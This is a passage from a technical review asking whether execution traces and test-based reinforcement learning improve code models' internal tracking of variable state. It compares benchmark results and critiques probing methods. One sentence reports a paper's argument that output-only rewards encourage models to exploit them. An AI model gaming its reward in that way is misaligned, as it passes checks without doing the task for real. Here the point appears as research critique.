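The model trained on traces solved four fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems but did better on MBPP. Gupta and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper that MBPP scores can mislead because some of its tests call functions with unusual names, such as `is_Power_Of_Two`. A model trained on tidied-up code writes `is_power_of_two` instead, and the test fails even if the function is correct. Most of the tidied-up code in this mixture came from another part of the corpus. If traces replaced some of it, the MBPP score could rise for that reason alone.

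The large gains in Go and Java are hard to trust. A model trained only on ordinary code scored 74.7% on the Go exercises, so a score of 17.8% probably reflects a problem with the form of the answers. Gupta and colleagues also appear to list the same model twice, with nearly identical results on the other tests but Java scores of 23.0% and 0.0%.

After fine-tuning, their best model, which had also trained on traces, scored 83.5% on HumanEval, compared with 76.8% for one that had started from ordinary code alone. But the best model's training mixture also contained rewritten code, exercises, developer tasks and conversations, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the traces.

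### Fine-tuning on faulty programs and their traces

NExT and SemCoder fine-tuned models to reason in words about execution, and both reported benefits. They represented execution differently, which made their results hard to compare.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, tested several trace representations on the same data. The data consisted of pairs of similar contest solutions, one faulty and one correct, along with a test that only the correct one passed. Models received the faulty program, the failing test and a trace of the run, and learned to write the correct program. A control model learned from the same pairs without traces. All of these models also trained on general examples of writing code and reasoning about it.

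They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with five kinds of trace. Two were explanations in the style of SemCoder, one of them written by GPT-4o. The others listed variable values, either beside the code, as in NExT, or separately. The table compares each control with the range of scores across the five:

| Model and training | MBPP repair | MBPP | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench (easy) | *CRUXEval* outputs |
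|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, no traces | 39.2% | 75.9% | 45.4% | 35.7% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, traces | 37.0–40.5% | 74.4–77.2% | 44.0–45.7% | 29.0–36.1% | 54.2–58.1% |
| Llama 3.1, no traces | 29.1% | 59.1% | 31.6% | 8.4% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1, traces | 22.2–29.4% | 59.4–61.9% | 30.4–33.4% | 9.7–16.0% | 52.8–58.0% |
| Gemma 2, no traces | 24.9% | 58.4% | 25.1% | 6.7% | 57.5% |
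| Gemma 2, traces | 22.8–26.2% | 58.1–62.9% | 26.9–29.5% | 8.0–13.0% | 55.8–58.2% |

No format was consistently best. SemCoder's style did best on MBPP repair, where it beat or matched every other format, but its largest advantage over a control was 1.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that traces don't significantly improve the models' ability to write code, noting that models trained without traces had the best score in seven of nine cases on the three code-writing benchmarks.

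That count makes traces look worse than they were. In five of the seven cases, the best model was the one without any fine-tuning, and in the other two it was trained on code-writing examples without the repair data. The matching control never came first. Of the 45 code-writing scores from models trained on traces, 31 were higher than the control's, 13 were lower and one was equal. Nearly all of the advantage came from Llama and Gemma, while DeepSeek-Coder did worse with traces more often than it did better.

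This isn't good evidence for traces either. Each control score is used in five comparisons, one per format, so one unlucky control run would make all five formats look good. Llama and Gemma originally scored 27.3% and 32.8% on easy LiveCodeBench problems. Fine-tuning also lowered both scores sharply, and traces recovered only a small part of the loss.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ widely in how much trace data they used. Traces added only about 7 to 21 million tokens to Wang and colleagues' repair data. Gupta and colleagues used about 10 billion tokens of traced programs, and about 1.5 trillion tokens of CWM's full mid-training mixture were traces, trajectories and related data. This difference in scale probably explains why only Meta's ablation shows a large gain in output prediction. In Wang and colleagues' study, traces barely changed output prediction scores, so the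 models may have learned little about execution that could transfer. But a shortage of data can't explain why SWE-bench scores stayed flat in Meta's ablation, because those models had learned to predict execution much better.

CWM had to predict the values in its traces, but in Wang and colleagues' main experiments the prompt already contained the trace, so the model could learn to use the values without learning to work them out. They also trained two versions of DeepSeek-Coder to write SemCoder-style explanations. These scored 42.0% and 39.1% on easy LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 31.5% and 29.0% when the prompt supplied the explanations and 35.7% for the control, which had none. The difference disappeared with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and neither version beat the control on MBPP repair. The result is a promising hint, but it comes from only a few training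 runs.

DeepSeek-Coder had already trained on a large amount of code, which may explain why it gained less than the two general models. But the comparison includes only one code model, so the pattern could easily be chance.

*Noise.* DeepSeek-Coder's 39.2% on MBPP repair is 148 of 378 problems, and the scores with traces are between 140 and 153 problems. Training on explanations written by GPT-4o gave the lowest of those scores, but it beat the control by 9.8 points on HumanEval repair. The training method mattered even more. Llama's control model scored 8.4% on easy LiveCodeBench problems when all its weights were trainable, and 31.5% with the lightest form of LoRA. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* warns that its differences of one or two points may be due to chance, because each comparison is a single run.

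*Extra text.* Adding traces made Wang and colleagues' repair data 1.6 to 2.7 times as long, so any gain might come from the extra text rather than the information in the traces. Meta's team and Gupta and colleagues kept the total number of tokens fixed, so traces displaced other data, and any benefit from the traces may only offset the loss of that data.

Some coding failures may also have little to do with execution. In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) gave recorded traces to models without special training. They chose tasks that Qwen2.5 models had failed to solve after five attempts at repair. On BigCodeBench, the models solved 299 of 1,014 tasks with traces and 227 with the same number of fresh attempts. (The paper's abstract gives a lower success rate for traces than these figures imply.) On LiveCodeBench, they solved 22 of 449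 with traces and 29 with fresh attempts, a difference that could be due to chance.

Even a perfect code world model's traces would be no more accurate than real ones, so if real traces don't help models repair their solutions to contest problems, predicted traces are unlikely to help either. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a trace helps with slips such as a wrong condition, but not when the model has misread the task or chosen the wrong algorithm. Their experiment doesn't test whether knowledge of execution would help a model avoid slips in its first draft.

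### A comparison that could settle it

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) compares training on 3,208 C files with and without records from a symbolic executor, a tool that analyzes a program for many possible inputs at once. Both models learn from the same programs, so differences in the programs can't explain the result, but the records may add training text.

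A fuller experiment would start from one base model and train four versions on the same programs and the same total number of tokens:

1. The programs and additional ordinary code.
2. The programs and correct traces, which the model has to predict.
3. The programs and correct traces, which the model can read but does not have to predict.
4. The programs and false traces in the correct format. For `f(3)`, `s` might go through 0, 0, 3 and 7 instead of 0, 0, 1 and 5.

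If version 2 did better than version 3, that would suggest that predicting the values matters. If it did better than version 4, extra text or a familiar format couldn't be the whole explanation. False traces might hurt performance, so version 2 would also have to beat version 1. Researchers would need to repeat each run several times, use both small and large amounts of trace data, and try more than one base model. They would also need to check that output prediction improved, since otherwise there would be little to transfer to writing code.

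### Unchanged pass rates and hidden states

As with test rewards, pass rates alone can't show what training does inside a model, so even a clear null result in such an experiment would leave that question open. In Meta's ablation, traces greatly improved output prediction, but anyone who looked only at SWE-bench would have concluded that they did nothing.

A model might compute `s` more reliably after trace training and still fail to repair a project because it edits the wrong file or misunderstands the bug report. It might also represent the values when it reads a finished program but not use them when it writes one. Researchers could test these possibilities by fitting the same probes to Meta's 8-billion-parameter models trained with and without traces, then changing the hidden states while each model writes code. If `s` could be decoded more accurately from the trace-trained model, but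 changing the represented value had no effect on the next line the model wrote, the training would have improved the representation without making it useful for writing.

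## Whether test rewards change the internal representation of state

Because pass rates can't show what a test reward does to a model's representation of variables, researchers have to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. A convincing comparison would need the following:

- *The same programs.* Both versions should read identical text, because a trained model writes different programs from its base model, and some programs are easier to follow than others.
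- *A new probe for each version.* Training can move information to different directions in the hidden state. An old probe then scores worse even if nothing has been lost.
- *Controls.* Control tasks and simple baselines should show that neither score comes from the probe's own learning.
- *A causal intervention on both versions.* If changing an intermediate value changes the answer as predicted only in the trained model, training has changed what the model does with the value, and not only what a probe can read.

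No published study of code models seems to meet all four conditions. The study closest to this question compares test rewards with a reward for giving the correct values of variables.

### A reward for stating values

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CODERL+*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 27,000 programming problems. One received only test rewards, through GRPO. The other, CodeRL+, also received a *state-prediction reward* for correctly stating the values of a program's variables. Both generated eight programs per problem and were trained with the same settings for up to 1,000 steps.

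The test reward is again 1 for a program that passes all its tests and 0 for any other.

The state-prediction tasks come from the model's own failures. When a program runs normally but gives a wrong result, the researchers save the program, its input and the names of its variables. Later they ask the model for the final value of each variable. If V is the set of variables, v_k is the true final value of variable k and v̂_k is the model's answer, the reward is the share of correct answers:

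$$R_{\text{sem}} = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{k \in V} \mathbb{1}[\hat{v}_k = v_k].$$

Jiang and colleagues ask only for final values because a long loop can pass through a huge number of states. They also include only simple types such as numbers and strings. The true values come from the same run that tests the program, so collecting them adds little work.

Suppose the model has to write the sum-of-squares function and produces this:

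```python
def f(n):
    s = 0
    m = n + 1
    for i in range(m):
        q = i * i
        s = s + q
    return s
```

The call `f(3)` should return 5 but returns 14, so the test reward is 0. The model later has to state the final values of the four variables that the function assigns:

| Variable | True final value | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| `m` | 4 | 4 |
| `i` | 3 | 3 |
| `q` | 9 | 9 |
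| `s` | 14 | 5 |

Three of the four answers are right, so the state-prediction reward is 0.75. The wrong answer is the value a correct program would have returned, so the model may have inferred it from the function's purpose.

The model receives the reward of 0 for its attempt to write the program and the reward of 0.75 for a separate attempt to describe the program's execution. Training begins with program-writing tasks only, and state-prediction tasks later make up 40% of each batch.

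The model can therefore learn something from a failed program even when all eight attempts at a problem fail and the test reward gives no signal. Suppose four of eight descriptions of the program's run earn a reward of 1 and the other four earn 0.75. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.125, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as it would give eight programs if half passed their tests.

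### Effects on the models' answers

Jiang and colleagues first tested how well the models infer state by asking them for the return value and the final value of every listed variable in programs from LiveCodeBench. An answer counted only if every value was right. Training with test rewards alone improved on the base model by about 4%. The models were prompted to reason step by step before answering, so this small gain may come from better reasoning in the written steps rather than a change in the internal representation.

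On ordinary output prediction, the effect of test rewards differed sharply between models:

| Model and training | Output prediction | HumanEval | LeetCode | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.8% | 88.4% | 50.6% | 34.3% |
| with test rewards | 66.0% | 87.2% | 60.0% | 35.4% |
| with CodeRL+ | 85.0% | 90.9% | 63.3% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7% | 68.9% | 12.8% | 10.9% |
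| with test rewards | 26.9% | 59.8% | 21.1% | 11.9% |
| with CodeRL+ | 40.9% | 70.7% | 34.4% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 31.1% | 70.1% | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| with test rewards | 28.0% | 65.2% | 17.8% | 17.4% |
| with CodeRL+ | 34.9% | 75.0% | 37.8% | 17.4% |

Llama became much better at LeetCode problems but much worse at predicting what programs return, so learning to write programs that pass tests doesn't necessarily improve a model's answers about execution. But Llama's HumanEval score also fell by 9 points, and Jiang and colleagues describe the training as unstable. The drop in output prediction could reflect general damage to the model or answers in the wrong format, rather than a specific loss of state tracking.

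The choice of algorithm mattered too. When Jiang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with test rewards using PPO instead of GRPO, it scored 61.0% on output prediction, and with REINFORCE++ it scored 58.7%, both close to the original 60.8%. These runs lowered the model's average score for writing code, so they are weak evidence of what successful training with test rewards would do. Still, only one of the five runs with test rewards alone clearly improved output prediction.

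CodeRL+ raised Qwen's output prediction to 85.0%. This is less surprising, because the added reward trains the model to state the final values of variables, and the returned value is often one of them.

Larger gains in output prediction did not go with larger gains in writing code. Compared with test rewards alone, CodeRL+ raised output prediction by 19.0 points for the larger Qwen model, 14.0 for Llama and 6.9 for the smaller Qwen model. Its advantages on LeetCode, in the same order, were 3.3, 13.3 and 20.0 points. Llama's LeetCode score almost tripled from its level before any reinforcement learning, although its output prediction did not improve over the same period.

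If better state tracking were the main reason for better code, we would expect models with larger gains in one to show larger gains in the other. Three models are too few to rule out that explanation, and the larger Qwen model had less room to improve on LeetCode. The added reward may also have helped in other ways, such as by keeping training stable or by providing a signal on problems the model always fails.

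Jiang and colleagues tried three changes to CodeRL+, and each made it worse:

- They drew state-prediction tasks from correct and incorrect programs alike. The model earned high rewards on these tasks during training, which suggests that they were too easy.
- They prepared the tasks in advance from the training data, so the programs no longer reflected the model's current mistakes.
- They rewarded only predictions about inputs and outputs, without the variables in between. Scores fell on all the tasks, which is the best evidence in the study that intermediate variables add something useful.

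### The probe comparison

Jiang and colleagues also compared the hidden states of the base model, the model trained with test rewards and CodeRL+. Their procedure was as follows:

1. They split each HumanEval problem into several prompts, each with one example of an input and its correct output.
2. Each model wrote a program for each prompt. The researchers ran the program on the example's input and recorded the final values of its numerical variables.
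3. They fed each program back to the model that had written it and saved the hidden states at the last place where each variable's name appears.
4. For every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the variable's final value. They first rescaled the values for each problem to run from −1 to 1.

The score is the mean squared error, so lower is better. CodeRL+ had a lower error than both other models at every layer, most clearly in the middle layers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that CodeRL+ strengthens the link between a program's text and its execution. They draw no conclusion about whether test rewards alone improved on the base model, the comparison that matters most for the dispute over test rewards.

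Even the result for CodeRL+ is hard to interpret, because each model was probed on its own programs, and these can differ in how predictable their values are. If the rescaled values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a probe that always answers 0 has an expected squared error of 1/3. If half of them are −1 and half are 1, its error is 1. One model could therefore have three times the error of another even if neither model's hidden states contained any information about the values. Jiang and colleagues could have avoided this by giving all three models the same programs, or by reporting how much of the variation in the values each probe explained.

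They also don't specify whether the models saw the original prompt along with the program in step 3. If the models saw only the program, their hidden states couldn't depend on the example's input. In the sum of squares, for instance, the model would have to represent the final value of `s` without knowing `n`. If the models also saw the prompt, it contained the correct output. The returned variable in a correct program ends with that value, so the probe might find a number copied from the prompt. CodeRL+ wrote more correct programs than the other models, so copying could have lowered its error the most.

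The probe's training and test examples came from the same problems, so a probe might identify the problem and predict values typical for it. A control task would help detect this, but Jiang and colleagues describe none. They also used only HumanEval and one base model, and they report no causal intervention.

Finally, the added reward trains the model on almost the same quantity that the probe measures. The result still isn't trivial, because the reward applied to written answers and the probe read hidden states. But it would show that a model can learn to represent values when it is rewarded for stating them, not that it learns to do so from passing tests.

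### Rewards for predicting outputs

Other researchers have trained models to predict what programs return, without asking about the variables in between. CodeI/O fine-tunes a model on explanations by a stronger model of how inputs lead to outputs and how to work backwards. *CodeReasoner* follows a round of instruction tuning with reinforcement learning on both kinds of prediction. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CodeBoost*, apply reinforcement learning to snippets of code, which don't need a written problem description. Jiang and colleagues compared all three with their own models, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

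| Training | Output prediction | Average of three code-writing tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 57.8% |
| CodeI/O | 57.2% | 51.6% |
| CodeBoost | 67.2% | 58.4% |
| CodeReasoner | 78.5% | 57.7% |
| Test rewards | 66.0% | 60.9% |
| CodeRL+ | 85.0% | 63.7% |

CodeReasoner improved output prediction by almost 18 points and left code writing unchanged. Training with test rewards improved code writing more and output prediction less. The training data differed as well as the rewards, but the comparison agrees with the Llama result that output prediction and code writing can change separately.

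The size of such gains also depends on the test. In Wang and colleagues' own evaluation, CodeBoost raised the same model's score for predicting outputs in *CRUXEval* only from 55.8% to 56.2%, and raised its scores on most code-writing tests by one to two points.

CodeI/O's poor result may be due more to its data than to its goal. *ExecVerify* examined 15,000 of its problems and found that even a strong reasoning model failed to solve 52.1% of them. SemCoder's data is instead too easy, since Qwen2.5-Coder 7B could already solve about 70% of a similar sample.

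*ExecVerify* itself offers a cleaner comparison between rewarding outputs and rewarding states. It trains the model to predict execution in one stage of reinforcement learning and to write code in another. In the prediction stage, the model answers up to ten questions per program about which line runs next and what value and type a variable then has. With the settings used in the main experiments, the reward is

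$$R = R_{\text{output}} + R_{\text{state}},$$

where R_output is 1 if the model predicts the program's output correctly and 0 otherwise, and R_state is the share of questions it answers correctly. A model that got the output wrong but three questions out of four right would therefore earn 0.75. After this stage, the model trains with test rewards.

The table compares several versions of the prediction stage. The middle column gives accuracy on variable values right after that stage, and the last column gives the average code-writing score after the later stage with test rewards.

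| Training before test rewards | Variable values | Writing code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 53.9% |
| Output and input prediction | 65.1% | 54.6% |
| Worked explanations, then output and input prediction | 67.2% | 54.9% |
| Worked explanations, then state questions as well | 74.5% | 57.1% |

The last two versions began with the same kind of worked explanations, so the 2.2-point difference in their code-writing scores probably comes from the state questions, unless it is due to chance. The original model scored 51.0% on writing code, so test rewards alone accounted for 2.9 points. The scores for variable values were measured before the test-reward stage, so they don't show how that stage affected state tracking.

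*ExecVerify* also trained versions of the model that were rewarded for only one kind of question. The version rewarded only for variable values got 75.7% of values and 54.6% of next lines right. The version rewarded only for predicting the next line got 68.8% of values and 74.7% of next lines right. In this experiment, training on values did little to teach the model which line would run next, the other part of program state.

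In *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead reward consistency between the steps of a model's written reasoning. They argue that a reward based only on the final output is sparse and encourages models to exploit it. They report average gains of 3.11 points on code reasoning in 17 languages and 5.33 points on mathematics. Like the scores in *ExecVerify*, these results measure only what models write.

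### Following one model through reinforcement learning

A few studies follow hidden states through reinforcement learning, but none tests whether a model computes the values of a program's variables. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* is the closest to code, using public checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code, a model trained by GRPO with a coding reward, over 2,400 training steps. The prompts again pair names with tasks, so the model only has to find the answer in the prompt, not compute it.

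A probe fitted before reinforcement learning got 86.4% of the pairs right at the start of training and 71.4% at the end. When the researchers fitted a new probe at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 79.2%. Using only the old probe would have roughly doubled the apparent loss. Even the smaller loss is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere reports no detectable trend for refitted probes during the same training.

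With ten pairs in the prompt, the model's own accuracy fell from 59.0% to 51.0%. The researchers recovered part of this loss by pushing the hidden state towards the answer a probe had found. So some of the information was still present at the end of training, even when the model answered incorrectly. These results come from a single training run, and the gaps in the paper's released material affect them too.

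The same paper compared four stages of another model, OLMo-2-7B. Supervised fine-tuning raised the probe's accuracy from 78.7% to 95.3% and cut the model's errors from 194 to 58 in 400 trials. Training on preferences between answers reduced the errors to 49. The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, reduced them only to 48, so almost all of the visible change in this model came earlier.

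Reinforcement learning may also change hidden states very little. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a preliminary comparison of four base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. On a set of safety prompts, the hidden states of each pair pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. The paper warns against generalizing from this, since testing a probe on a model that has barely changed can't show whether probes still work after training.

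Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined what such small changes consist of in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large set. These directions often correspond to recognizable features of the text. The team trained a single autoencoder on hidden states from 13 checkpoints so that they could track the same features across all of them.

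Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in the late layers. Features for arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting and the start of a new step became stronger, while features for the objects and units in a problem became weaker. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. When Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the base model's hidden states, without any reinforcement learning, this share rose to 19.2%. Accuracy measured without regard to format changed much less.

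Most of the early gain therefore came from formatting answers better. Longer training also improved the reasoning somewhat, since accuracy ignoring format rose from 30.0% to 40.8% over another 2,000 steps. If code models behave similarly, part of any change in output prediction after reinforcement learning may be unrelated to tracking variables. Researchers could check this by scoring correctness and format separately, as Du and colleagues did.

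### Information that a model keeps but stops using

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, explain why probing a model before and after training isn't enough. They distinguish three things that can happen to information a model has already learned when a new reward doesn't depend on it. The model may *erase* the information. It may *reroute* its decisions, so that the information remains but no longer affects them. Or it may *rescale* the information, which then accounts for less of the variation in the hidden states but still affects decisions.

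To tell these apart, the researchers trained small networks on sequences from artificial random processes. Each process has hidden variables whose probabilities an ideal observer could calculate from the sequence so far. After pre-training, the networks represented these probabilities. The researchers then introduced a reward that depended on one hidden variable but not another. To test whether a network still used the unrewarded variable, they swapped one sequence for another that differed only in what it revealed about that variable, and checked whether the network's decision changed.

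Supervised fine-tuning rerouted the information. A probe recovered the part relevant to the next token 98% as well as before, but that part's effect on the model's decisions fell to 15% of its original size. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect unless it included a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training erased the information only in a stress test that ran for 50,000 steps with strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking a network's weights.

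The penalty matters because of how it changes probabilities. If π_ref(a) is the original probability of an answer a, q(a) is its expected reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{q(a)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model writes one correct program with probability 0.3, another correct program with probability 0.1 and a wrong one with probability 0.6. With a reward of 1 for a correct program and a KL penalty of weight β = 1, the new probabilities are about 0.48, 0.16 and 0.36. The first correct program is still three times as likely as the second, so whatever led the model to prefer it still affects what it writes. Without the penalty, any split of probability between the two correct programs earns the same reward, and the preference can disappear or become extreme. In Li and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3 models, the preference became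 ten to twenty times as strong. They note that most current training recipes leave the penalty out, as *ExecVerify* does.

Tracking program state can help a model earn a test reward, but many details of a run don't affect whether the program passes. A probe may recover those details equally well before and after training even if the model has stopped using them.

Li and colleagues also found that rescaling can distort a probe's results. When they trained new linear probes for a limited number of steps, the probes were slower to learn information that accounted for less of the hidden state's variation. In an extreme case, a probe did no better on a network that still held the information than on an untrained one. Jiang and colleagues trained their probes for a fixed ten passes over the data, so the lower error with CodeRL+ could mean that the values had become more prominent in the hidden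 states, without any increase in the information the states held.

### The unprobed checkpoints of CWM

Meta released versions of CWM from after mid-training, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. These would allow a direct comparison, before and after training with test rewards, of a model that had already learned from recorded states. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have probed these versions for program state.

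The scores in *CWM* are weak evidence that test rewards improved the model's use of written reasoning more than its internal computation. Reinforcement learning clearly improved CWM's output prediction only when the model reasoned in writing.

Comparing CWM's fine-tuned and final versions would require another control to isolate the effect of test rewards, because the last training stage also repeated some fine-tuning data that included execution traces. Better state tracking in the final version could come from those traces.
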